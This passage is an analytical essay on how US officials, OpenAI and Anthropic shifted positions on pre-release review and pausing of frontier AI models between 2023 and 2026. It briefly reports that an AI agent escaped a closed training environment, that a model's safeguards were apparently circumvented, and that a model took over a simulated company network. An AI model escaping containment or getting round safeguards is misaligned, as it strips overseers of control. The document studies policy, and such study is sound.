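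*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts that companies with early access warned officials that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. On 30 April the administration blocked Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly compared the review he had in mind to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In early May, the *New York Times* reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their new models.

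The White House then invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. He called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on flights. He told reporters that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of" the lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order that was mostly about defending the government's own computers. Under the draft, developers could choose to show the government their most capable models before release, and mandatory licensing was expressly ruled out.

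Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, which Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) identifies as the main difference between the two versions. The signed order still bars its use to create mandatory licensing.

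On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had prompted the directive by raising concerns with the White House. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risks. The government also barred the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

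### "Hoax", "super intelligence" and "guardrails"

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On 29 September, he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", and technology executives signed a separate accord (Fox Business, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). In the accord, the companies promised to regulate themselves, which Trump praised as "morally binding", according to a Deadline report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

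In early October 2026, Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend an AI policy within 120 days. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

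Some of these remarks sound like reversals but may not be. Someone can put the probability of human extinction at almost zero and that of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack at 50%, so the "hoax" remark in September is compatible with reviewing models for hacking ability. A person can also support voluntary guardrails while opposing robust regulation. The new name for the technology didn't change what any company has to do.

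That leaves three changes to explain. By May 2026, officials who had mocked safety testing were planning pre-release reviews. Trump refused to sign an order on 21 May and signed almost the same one on 2 June. Ten days after he signed an order that ruled out compulsory approval, his government shut down two models that were already on sale.

### What officials had expected

The record contains few forecasts that can be scored. Vance's claim that AI will never replace human beings has no date or test. He also said that over half of an estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 would probably go to the United States. That forecast is easy to check, but it concerns investment and could come true whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Sacks's attack on Anthropic was about the company's motives. A company can exaggerate a danger for commercial reasons while the danger grows, so even proof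 that Sacks was right about Anthropic would not be evidence about the threat from hackers.

None of these officials predicted that AI would be useless for cyberattacks, and Lutnick put cybersecurity first on CAISI's list of risks. It is fairer to criticize them for acting as if the danger were distant and for giving up one way to monitor it. Biden's order had directed the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' attempts to make their own models misbehave, and Just Security points out that the repeal ended this plan. The government still had some information because CAISI kept testing models. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) puts CAISI's total at 40 evaluations before release, at least nominally.

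Sacks did make a dated forecast after leaving his post. When Hassett compared the planned review to the FDA, Sacks answered that Chinese and other models would have "advanced cyber capabilities within the next six months". An observer could score that forecast, except that "advanced" is vague. The two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. If foreign developers were about to have the same capabilities, reviewing American models would keep those capabilities from hackers for only a few months, and Sacks wanted the government to harden its computers instead.

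### Whether Mythos was a surprise

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been tracking the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete alone, as one measure of its ability. A task's length is the time it would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The slower rate would almost triple the length in a year, and the faster rate would increase it almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin.

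AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step sequence that AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, half the total.

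Estimates differ on how far ahead of schedule Mythos was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 2 to 3 months ahead. *How good is Mythos?*, by the blogger pointestimate, pooled a different set of results and got a median of three-quarters of a month, though the blogger calls the pooling a sanity check. It relies heavily on a test called CyberGym, which may have little room left to show a jump, since Mythos scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch's figure seems the better guide, though its trend covers little more than a year.

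Even if Epoch is right, the surprise was about timing. Someone who extended the trend would have expected a model like Mythos in about November 2026, before Trump's second term was half over, and someone who accepted the blogger's figure would have expected it before the end of April. Neither could reasonably have planned for four years without such a model.

There were warnings as well as trend lines. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 marked a notable jump in February 2026. But the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey weren't much better prepared than the government, since they too had underestimated AI's progress at hacking in 2025. The commentator thezvi observes in *Claude Mythos #3* that a wider index of AI ability followed a remarkably clear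 line "until Mythos breaks high". He thinks this should have surprised nobody, because Mythos was bigger than its predecessors, but outsiders couldn't know beforehand that Anthropic had managed to train such a large model.

If an official had given a 30% chance to seeing such a model by the summer, the news of its arrival in April 2026 was a moderate surprise and could justify a moderate change of belief. It could also justify a large change of position, because an official can wait for better information when a danger is a year away but not when it is a month away. The insurer in the previous section could change position on a sound forecast for the same reason.

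People with different interests reacted too. The *"Claude Mythos AI" directory* lists a report by Mozur and Satariano on emergency responses from central banks and intelligence agencies around the world. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models. Even Sacks conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". Many of them were responding to the same announcement by a company with a commercial interest, so their reactions aren't independent. But AISI had run its own tests and had no product to sell. There is a strong case that officials were responding to real news in April and early May.

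Poor forecasting explains another part of the record, the administration's slow response as AI models got better at hacking. When Vance spoke in Paris, no model could do AISI's expert-level tasks, and a relaxed view of AI hacking was easy to defend. That view became harder to defend every few months, but the administration's public position hardly changed until a company announced that its own product was too dangerous to sell. If officials had decided in 2025 how to respond to a model like Mythos, they could have adopted an existing plan in April instead of starting to argue about one.

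### A government with several beliefs

In spring 2026, one group of American officials was phasing Anthropic's models out of government over six months, while another was helping more agencies use them. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused a contract allowing "all lawful use" of its technology. Platformer describes officials trying to get around a legal obstacle their colleagues had created. Different officials believed and did different things in those weeks, so nobody can say what "the government" as a whole believed about Anthropic's models.

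A group can lack a consistent belief even when each member has one. Suppose three officials must decide whether to review models before release, and each supports a review only if the models are dangerous and a review would help.

| | Are the models dangerous? | Would a review help? | Supports a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
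| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the president asks the three officials to vote on the review, it loses two to one. If he asks them first about the danger and then about the remedy, a majority supports each, and he concludes that he should order a review. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The government's position can reverse because someone asked the question differently, even if none of the officials changed their mind. Sacks's view in May was close to that of official B.

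According to Görgen, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency, while Sacks and his allies in venture capital saw it as an American asset that needed protection from regulators. The division wasn't perfectly neat, since Wiles reportedly played down Hassett's comparison with the FDA. Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were also fighting over who should test the models.

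Suppose that a president with no firm view of his own adopts the estimate of whichever adviser he spoke to last. One adviser puts the chance of a serious attack at 20%, the other puts it at 4%, and the threshold for acting is 10%. The government's position reverses each time he switches advisers, although neither adviser has learned anything or changed his mind. Every switch adds 0.16², or about 0.026, to the movement in the president's apparent belief. After seven switches the total is about 0.18, which is excess movement because a rational person starting at 20% should expect only 0.16 before the question is settled.

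The events just before each decision in 2026 look more like this than like a single person learning.

| Date | Decision | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Block wider access to Mythos | Warnings from companies with early access |
| 21 May | Cancel the signing | Calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg |
| 2 June | Sign a similar order | Further argument inside the White House |
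| 12 June | Restrict two Anthropic models | A warning from Amazon's chief executive |
| End of June | Lift the restrictions | Talks with Anthropic |

Two of the five decisions followed warnings about what a model could do. The accounts of 21 May and 2 June give no sign that anyone had learned anything new about AI's abilities. The calls before the cancelled signing came from the heads of two AI companies, Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at xAI, and from a former official whom a serving official accused of having "derailed" the order "unbeknownst to anybody". Görgen points out that none of the three had held a government post during the negotiations they overturned.

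Later evidence also points to stable factions. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported on 6 October that Bessent and Wiles were still encouraging some oversight behind the scenes, and that Sacks was still wary of anything that might slow development. The government had changed course several times since May, but all three held roughly the same positions as at the start.

A single decision-maker whose belief sits very close to the threshold could also explain the swings, because small pieces of news could reverse the position repeatedly. A rational person at 9% can have up to a nine in eleven chance of reaching 11% at some point, so crossing a threshold of 10% isn't remarkable. But changing position has downsides, especially when the chief executives of several companies are already on their way to a ceremony, and someone whose belief hardly moves would normally wait. Nor does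 this explain why the switches followed phone calls.

Sacks, the strongest opponent of regulation, left the White House less than two weeks before Mythos appeared, so either his absence or the new model could explain the sudden interest in reviews in April. He left because of a limit on working days and can't have been responding to Anthropic's announcement. In May he helped stop the order by telephone, which suggests that his access to the president mattered more than his job title.

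Voters seem to have mattered less, or at least more slowly. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement urged him to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought falling poll numbers might tempt him to do so, but he did the opposite. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the June order put him at odds with most of the country before the midterm elections, though he evidently felt he had to be seen doing something. Public anxiety about AI was fairly steady over those weeks, so it can't explain why he refused to sign on 21 May but signed on 2 June. It better explains the new name in September, which Politico described as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development.

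Much of the evidence about the factions comes from unnamed officials who belong to them, and people who lose a policy dispute would rather blame a secret phone call than a better argument. Even the attribution of quotations is uncertain. Görgen attributes the remark that the draft was "just something doomers wanted" to an unnamed source, while Lennett attributes it to Sacks. The reason Trump gave in public, the lead over China, was also one of Sacks's arguments, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sacks persuaded him or reminded him of something he already believed.

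### The administration's own account

Officials say they never reversed their position. Trump opens the June order by repeating that the country leads in AI because it refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then says that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but introduces "new national security considerations" that agencies have to deal with together. On this account, the policy was always to let companies build and to protect the country from specific threats, such as Mythos.

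Much of the record supports them. In Paris, Vance left room for safety concerns, Lutnick told CAISI to test for hacking ability ten months before Mythos, and both versions of the order ruled out mandatory licensing. In both May and November, Trump judged regulation by whether it would make the country lose its lead over China. He could keep that aim throughout and still reject one measure and accept another.

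That description fits the 12 days between the cancelled signing and the real one better than critics acknowledge. Suppose each day of review does 1 unit of harm, and a 90-day review would prevent 450 units of harm from a serious attack. The review is then worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack is above 90/450, or 20%. If defenders find most of the flaws early, a 30-day review might still prevent 300 units, which lowers the threshold to 10%. A president who puts the chance of an attack at 15% should refuse to sign the first order and agree to sign the second. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start might have been enough for defenders in the case of Mythos. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* describes weeks of deliberation about how to get early access while regulating lightly. The phone calls may have improved the order, at least by the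 president's own standard.

The 12 June directive is much harder to fit in. Sacks had warned that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory, and critics could answer that the order forbade it. Ten days after the signing, the government nevertheless used export controls to impose compulsory restrictions, without any published standard for when a model was too dangerous. It had just accepted that companies would decide for themselves whether to submit to review. Anthropic's objection that other models had the same weakness may have been self-serving, but the government withdrew the restrictions within three weeks.

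Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, defended the lack of fixed rules in an interview with Curi. He said the biggest mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge", because regulation built on it would have unintended consequences. He and other officials prefer outside audits whose results go to company boards, and argue that securities law gives these audits real force. A policy that can change quickly has some merit when forecasts are as poor as those for AI hacking have been. A detailed law passed in February 2025 might have focused on the wrong dangers.

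But officials can keep that flexibility and still say in advance what would make them act. The January 2025 order and the June 2025 statement named no level of ability at which the government would start reviewing models. The June 2026 order partly fills this gap by requiring the NSA to set such a level for hacking, but the test is classified, so companies and voters can't check whether officials are following it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as company-by-company intervention with few published standards, where firms must deal with personalities as much as with policy.

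Kupor also told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" because everyone agreed that "we need to win". They may well have agreed on that and still disagreed about reviews. Wiles and Bessent could want reviews because a serious attack would make the country lose its lead, and Sacks could oppose them because delay would do the same. They had been divided over reviews since April, and Trump has now given the question to a task force that includes both sides.

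## Sam Altman and OpenAI on government approval of AI models, 2023–2026

Sam Altman spoke for OpenAI throughout, whereas the Trump administration changed position as different officials won the argument. Altman proposed licences for powerful AI models in 2023, called prior government approval "disastrous" in 2025, and in November 2026 proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. He was answering a different question each time, although the sequence looks like a double reversal.

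### The three questions

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on rules for AI on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). He told them to assume that some people in the field might use AI, intentionally or not, to kill everyone. Altman said he would create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke licences when necessary. He would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and require independent audits.

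His written evidence was more tentative. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capability. Registration would only require a company to tell the government about a model, while licensing would require it to wait for permission. He wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023).

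In Lima-Strong's transcript of the 8 May 2025 hearing, "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. He then asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America copied the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered that it would be disastrous, then talked mostly about other things, such as rules on training data, the supply of chips and the danger of setting standards too early.

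On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* unprompted. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold.

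### Comparing answers to different questions

Kennedy asked Altman for remedies to an assumed danger, while Cruz asked how much damage approval would do, assuming it would be heavy-handed. Almost anyone would oppose a heavy-handed version of a policy, including people who support a lighter one, so Altman's two most quoted answers don't strictly contradict each other.

A fairer method is to choose one neutral question and use everything a person said to infer how they would have answered it on each date. Here the question could be "Should a company need the government's permission to release a model above some level of capability?" In 2023 Altman's answer was yes, or at least that the government should consider requiring this.

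At a Senate hearing in 2025, Altman had several chances to call for licensing again, but he never mentioned a licence. Senator Brian Schatz told him that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of it going too far. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary evaluations by outsiders, Altman called external testers a critical part of OpenAI's process. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the government's standards institute needed to set AI standards, and Altman was the only one of the four witnesses who didn't say yes.

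Those omissions are better evidence of a reversal than the word "disastrous", because if Altman had still wanted licences for a handful of companies, he could have told Schatz so in one sentence. His written testimony, where he could choose what to discuss, also suggests a reversal. His 2023 testimony proposed licensing or registration, but *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) contained no proposal for government oversight of models. The committees' choice of subject probably explains some of this difference, since the 2023 hearing was about rules for AI and the 2025 hearing was about the AI race.

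| | May 2023 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which reforms would you make? | How harmful would heavy-handed approval be? | None |
| Who decides whether a model may go ahead | A government agency | Companies, under light federal rules | Not stated |
| What the rules would restrict | Developing and releasing the most capable models | Left vague | How far AI exceeds people |
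| Testing | Compulsory, with independent audits | By the company and outside testers | Proof of safeguards at each threshold |

The positions in the first two columns are opposed on who decides, and they also differ in scope. Altman's licences would have covered only the most capable models, and Cruz didn't limit his question to those. Cruz's comparison with Europe added to the confusion, because the EU's AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce their risks but doesn't require a government licence before release. In that respect, Altman's 2023 proposal was stricter than the European law Cruz was attacking.

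Some of Altman's views hardly changed. In both hearings he supported outside testing and American leadership, and said companies should release AI gradually so that society has time to adapt.

Parts of the 2026 proposal also date back to 2023. Altman told senators that year that "to be effective we do need something global", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Six days later, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year. It also called for an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

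One sentence from 2026 sounds like a reversal of Altman and Brockman's 2023 essay, but it is compatible with what they wrote then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. In 2023 they had written that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might need a global surveillance regime that could still fail. That earlier claim was about whether anyone could stop it, not whether they would prefer never building it to losing human control.

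### The forecasts on record

Altman gave no date for very capable AI in his 2023 testimony, and no probability of catastrophe. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't told senators his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", which is too vague to score as a forecast.

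He came closer to a forecast in an essay published six days later, which mentioned existential risk and described it as "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. But "conceivable" is also too vague to score.

By 2025 Altman was much more definite. He wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He recalled that Brockman had told senators in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, a range that almost any outcome would fit. Altman also predicted that OpenAI would release AI agents in 2025 for real-world tasks such as making doctor's appointments. He hedged his predictions for the next two years, which made them harder to score. He wrote that AI "may" bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and that robots "could" raise productivity in 2027.

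Altman's 2023 date was for AI that beats experts in most fields, while his 2025 date was for AGI, which he described as a "weakly defined term" for a system that works at a human level in many fields. The second milestone is easier, so we can't conclude that he had brought his forecast forward by four years. But he had gone from calling the first conceivable to being confident about the second, and nothing in the record suggests that he expected slower progress than before. If he had dropped licensing because AI had disappointed him, he would have had no reason to promise AGI within four years.

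Altman's estimate of the risk is less clear. In 2025 he wrote that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", which sounds more optimistic than his 2023 statement that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks". Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100. If a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good, the expected good is at least 100 times the expected harm only when the probability of catastrophe is about 1% or lower. If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the probability has to be about 0.1% or lower.

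The phrase should not be read as a forecast of that kind. Just before it, Altman wrote that AGI would create new areas of risk and would not realise its full potential unless it was safe. At the hearing he told Senator John Fetterman that AI would be able to do things "that we can't quite wrap our heads around", and that people should approach it with humility and some caution. He may have become less worried between 2023 and 2025, but the only sign of it is a change in tone before an audience that wanted to hear about winning.

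### Why the position changed in 2025

If Altman's forecast of AI's abilities had risen and his view of the danger hadn't clearly fallen, something else probably changed, possibly the downside of requiring approval. If a close foreign rival makes delay three times as damaging, the probability of harm from AI needed to justify licensing also triples, for example from 10% to 30%. Someone who puts that probability at 20% throughout will support licensing at first and oppose it later.

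Altman's stated reasons partly fit this. He told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", but he had already spoken of American leadership in 2023, when he was asking for licences. When Cruz asked him about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had alarmed investors in January 2025, Altman called it "not a huge deal". That is an odd answer if Chinese competition had changed his mind, although a chief executive also has reasons to play down a rival.

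Altman gave Schatz another explanation, that his fear of excessive policy had grown "as I've learned more about how the world works". His main example was Europe, where he said a long process before release kept users waiting for new products. Sincere doubts of this kind could explain the reversal by themselves. But he had already said in 2023 that safety requirements must be flexible enough to keep up with the technology. In 2025 he did not propose a quicker licence or one that fewer models needed, though either could have addressed the problem of delay.

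Altman's audience had certainly changed. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and in January 2025 Altman had joined him to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American AI infrastructure. In his opening statement, Cruz said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported paternalistic rules. OpenAI wanted faster permits for power and data centres from the politicians Altman was addressing, and defending a licensing agency at the hearing would have risked their goodwill.

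The heads of AMD and Microsoft endorsed Altman's answer about prior approval, although Microsoft had supported licensing in 2023. Because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and largest backer, and AMD sells chips to AI companies, their agreement adds little evidence that licensing was a bad idea. Marcus is a more useful comparison because he had no model to sell. In 2023 he asked for a safety review like the one for new medicines, and for an agency that could recall products. Neither his argument that year nor Altman's depended on who was president.

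Critics often point to commercial interest, which is hard to rule out. In 2023, OpenAI was one of the few companies that could easily have met the conditions of a licence, and licensing might have kept smaller rivals out. In 2025, with more than 500 million weekly users, it had more to lose from delays. In 2026, limits that applied to everyone would have stopped competitors from overtaking it while it was being careful. But because commercial interest fits all three positions, it wouldn't have helped anyone predict which one came next. Commercial interest and the new administration probably both made the 2025 position more attractive. There is much less evidence that Altman had changed his mind about AI itself.

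### New evidence in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI could more plausibly claim to have new evidence. On 6 September it reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to follow human intentions and values) well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also admitted it didn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people.

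Later that month, an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost".

Altman had told Fetterman in 2025 that AI tools would start helping to create their successors, so rapid automation of research was roughly what he had forecast and gave him little new reason to worry. The escape may have surprised him, though in 2023 he had named that kind of ability as one to test for.

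Slow progress on safety is the more likely reason for a change of belief. In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. More than three years later, its chief scientist was warning that no lab had done enough. Setting the goal doesn't show that OpenAI expected to meet it, but if it did, it had good reason to become more worried. Actors can also change their position because a danger they already expected has come closer, as American officials may have done when Mythos appeared.

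The evidence explains the direction of the change better than its timing. Pachocki's warning came three days after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Mink notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that the company launched the model with confident claims about its alignment. By November there was also more to gain from seeming careful, and Anthropic announced a delay to its own next model the same day OpenAI published its proposal.

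### What the 2026 proposal leaves open

Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. She reports no timetable or probability of catastrophe either.

They also suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Language models already predict text far better than people do, so companies would still have to agree on what score would count as smarter than people. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*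 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Because the 2026 proposal doesn't name an enforcer, it is unclear how far Altman has moved from his 2025 position. If companies have to prove their safeguards to a government, he has returned to prior approval, but if they only have to convince each other, the proposal is close to what he told Cruz's committee, which was that the industry should work out its own standards first. Pachocki has gone further than his employers by calling for mandatory standards, but according to Mink he would accept auditors, governments or international bodies as enforcers, so his version doesn't settle whether companies would need a government's approval.

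Downes's commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that loosens only after a company proves something can still hold the company back if someone judges the proof. Other critics had already doubted OpenAI's motives in April, when it published a paper on economic policy for superintelligence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* (2026) reported that some called the paper's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

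These gaps weaken the proposal as evidence of what Altman and Brockman believe. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that OpenAI's leaders would give up a profitable model to keep people in control. Leaders who would do so might have an 80% chance of publishing a proposal this open-ended, and leaders who wouldn't might have a 60% chance, because it commits them to so little. The observer should then raise the estimate only to 57%. If the proposal had named an outside auditor and a perplexity score that OpenAI expected to reach within a year, the chances of publishing it might have been 50% for leaders who would give up the model and 10% for leaders who wouldn't. The observer should then raise the estimate from 50% to 83%.

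OpenAI can reasonably argue that it can't set a shared limit alone and has to start the discussion somewhere. A company that named a strict number before its rivals agreed might fall behind. But OpenAI could publish the limit it would accept if its rivals did too, which would bind it only if they agreed. Until it does, the September pause is better evidence of real worry than the November proposal, because OpenAI gave something up when it paused, although the public has only the company's word for how much.

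## Anthropic's promises to pause, 2023–2026

In 2023 Anthropic wrote down the conditions under which it would stop training more powerful models, so observers could compare its later conduct with its own rules instead of guessing at its reasons. The company withdrew its promise to stop in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed its next model, although its rules did not require it to.

### The promise and its revisions

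The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and dealt with catastrophes. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. It adopted the rules "unilaterally", so the promise didn't depend on what its rivals did. The policy itself was a little less blunt. Its levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause, according to PC Gamer's account of the original text.

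In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". The same sentence opens Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite. But the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company was changing the conditions around the promise.

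| Date | Version | Main changes to the promise or its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 1.0 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | A model's ability to replicate by itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; new threshold for speeding up AI research |
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance; new threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
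| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Security at level 3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Promise to pause alone withdrawn |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Note that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | Threshold for automated research rewritten again |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it couldn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The policy now requires it to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which at that point meant models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it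 has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause. Their reaction was negative at first, then softened. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had let many people believe its commitments were binding, although it had always kept the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

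### What a condition lets an observer check

A promise to stop under a stated condition has four possible outcomes.

| Condition met? | Does the company pause? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It kept its promise, and its views needn't have changed |
| Yes | No | It broke its promise |
| No | Yes | It changed its mind, or something happened that it hadn't planned for |
| No | No | Nothing to explain |

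The promise also implies a forecast, although it contains no probability. A company that expected to reach the danger level within a year, with its safeguards far from ready, would be promising to halt its business. By making the promise, Anthropic implied that it expected its safeguards to be ready in time, or that it was willing to halt if they weren't.

If a company rewrites the condition for pausing, its record no longer shows whether its safeguards were ready in time. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of reaching its danger level within five years, and it redefines the level whenever its test results get close. After five years it will have kept every promise and never paused. A company whose safeguards were always ready in time would have the same record.

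Something like this seems to have happened on a small scale in 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May that the company had released Claude 4 Opus, a model it classed as risky, without first defining the next safety level as it had once promised. Anthropic had removed that commitment on 31 March. It had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, which few people would have read.

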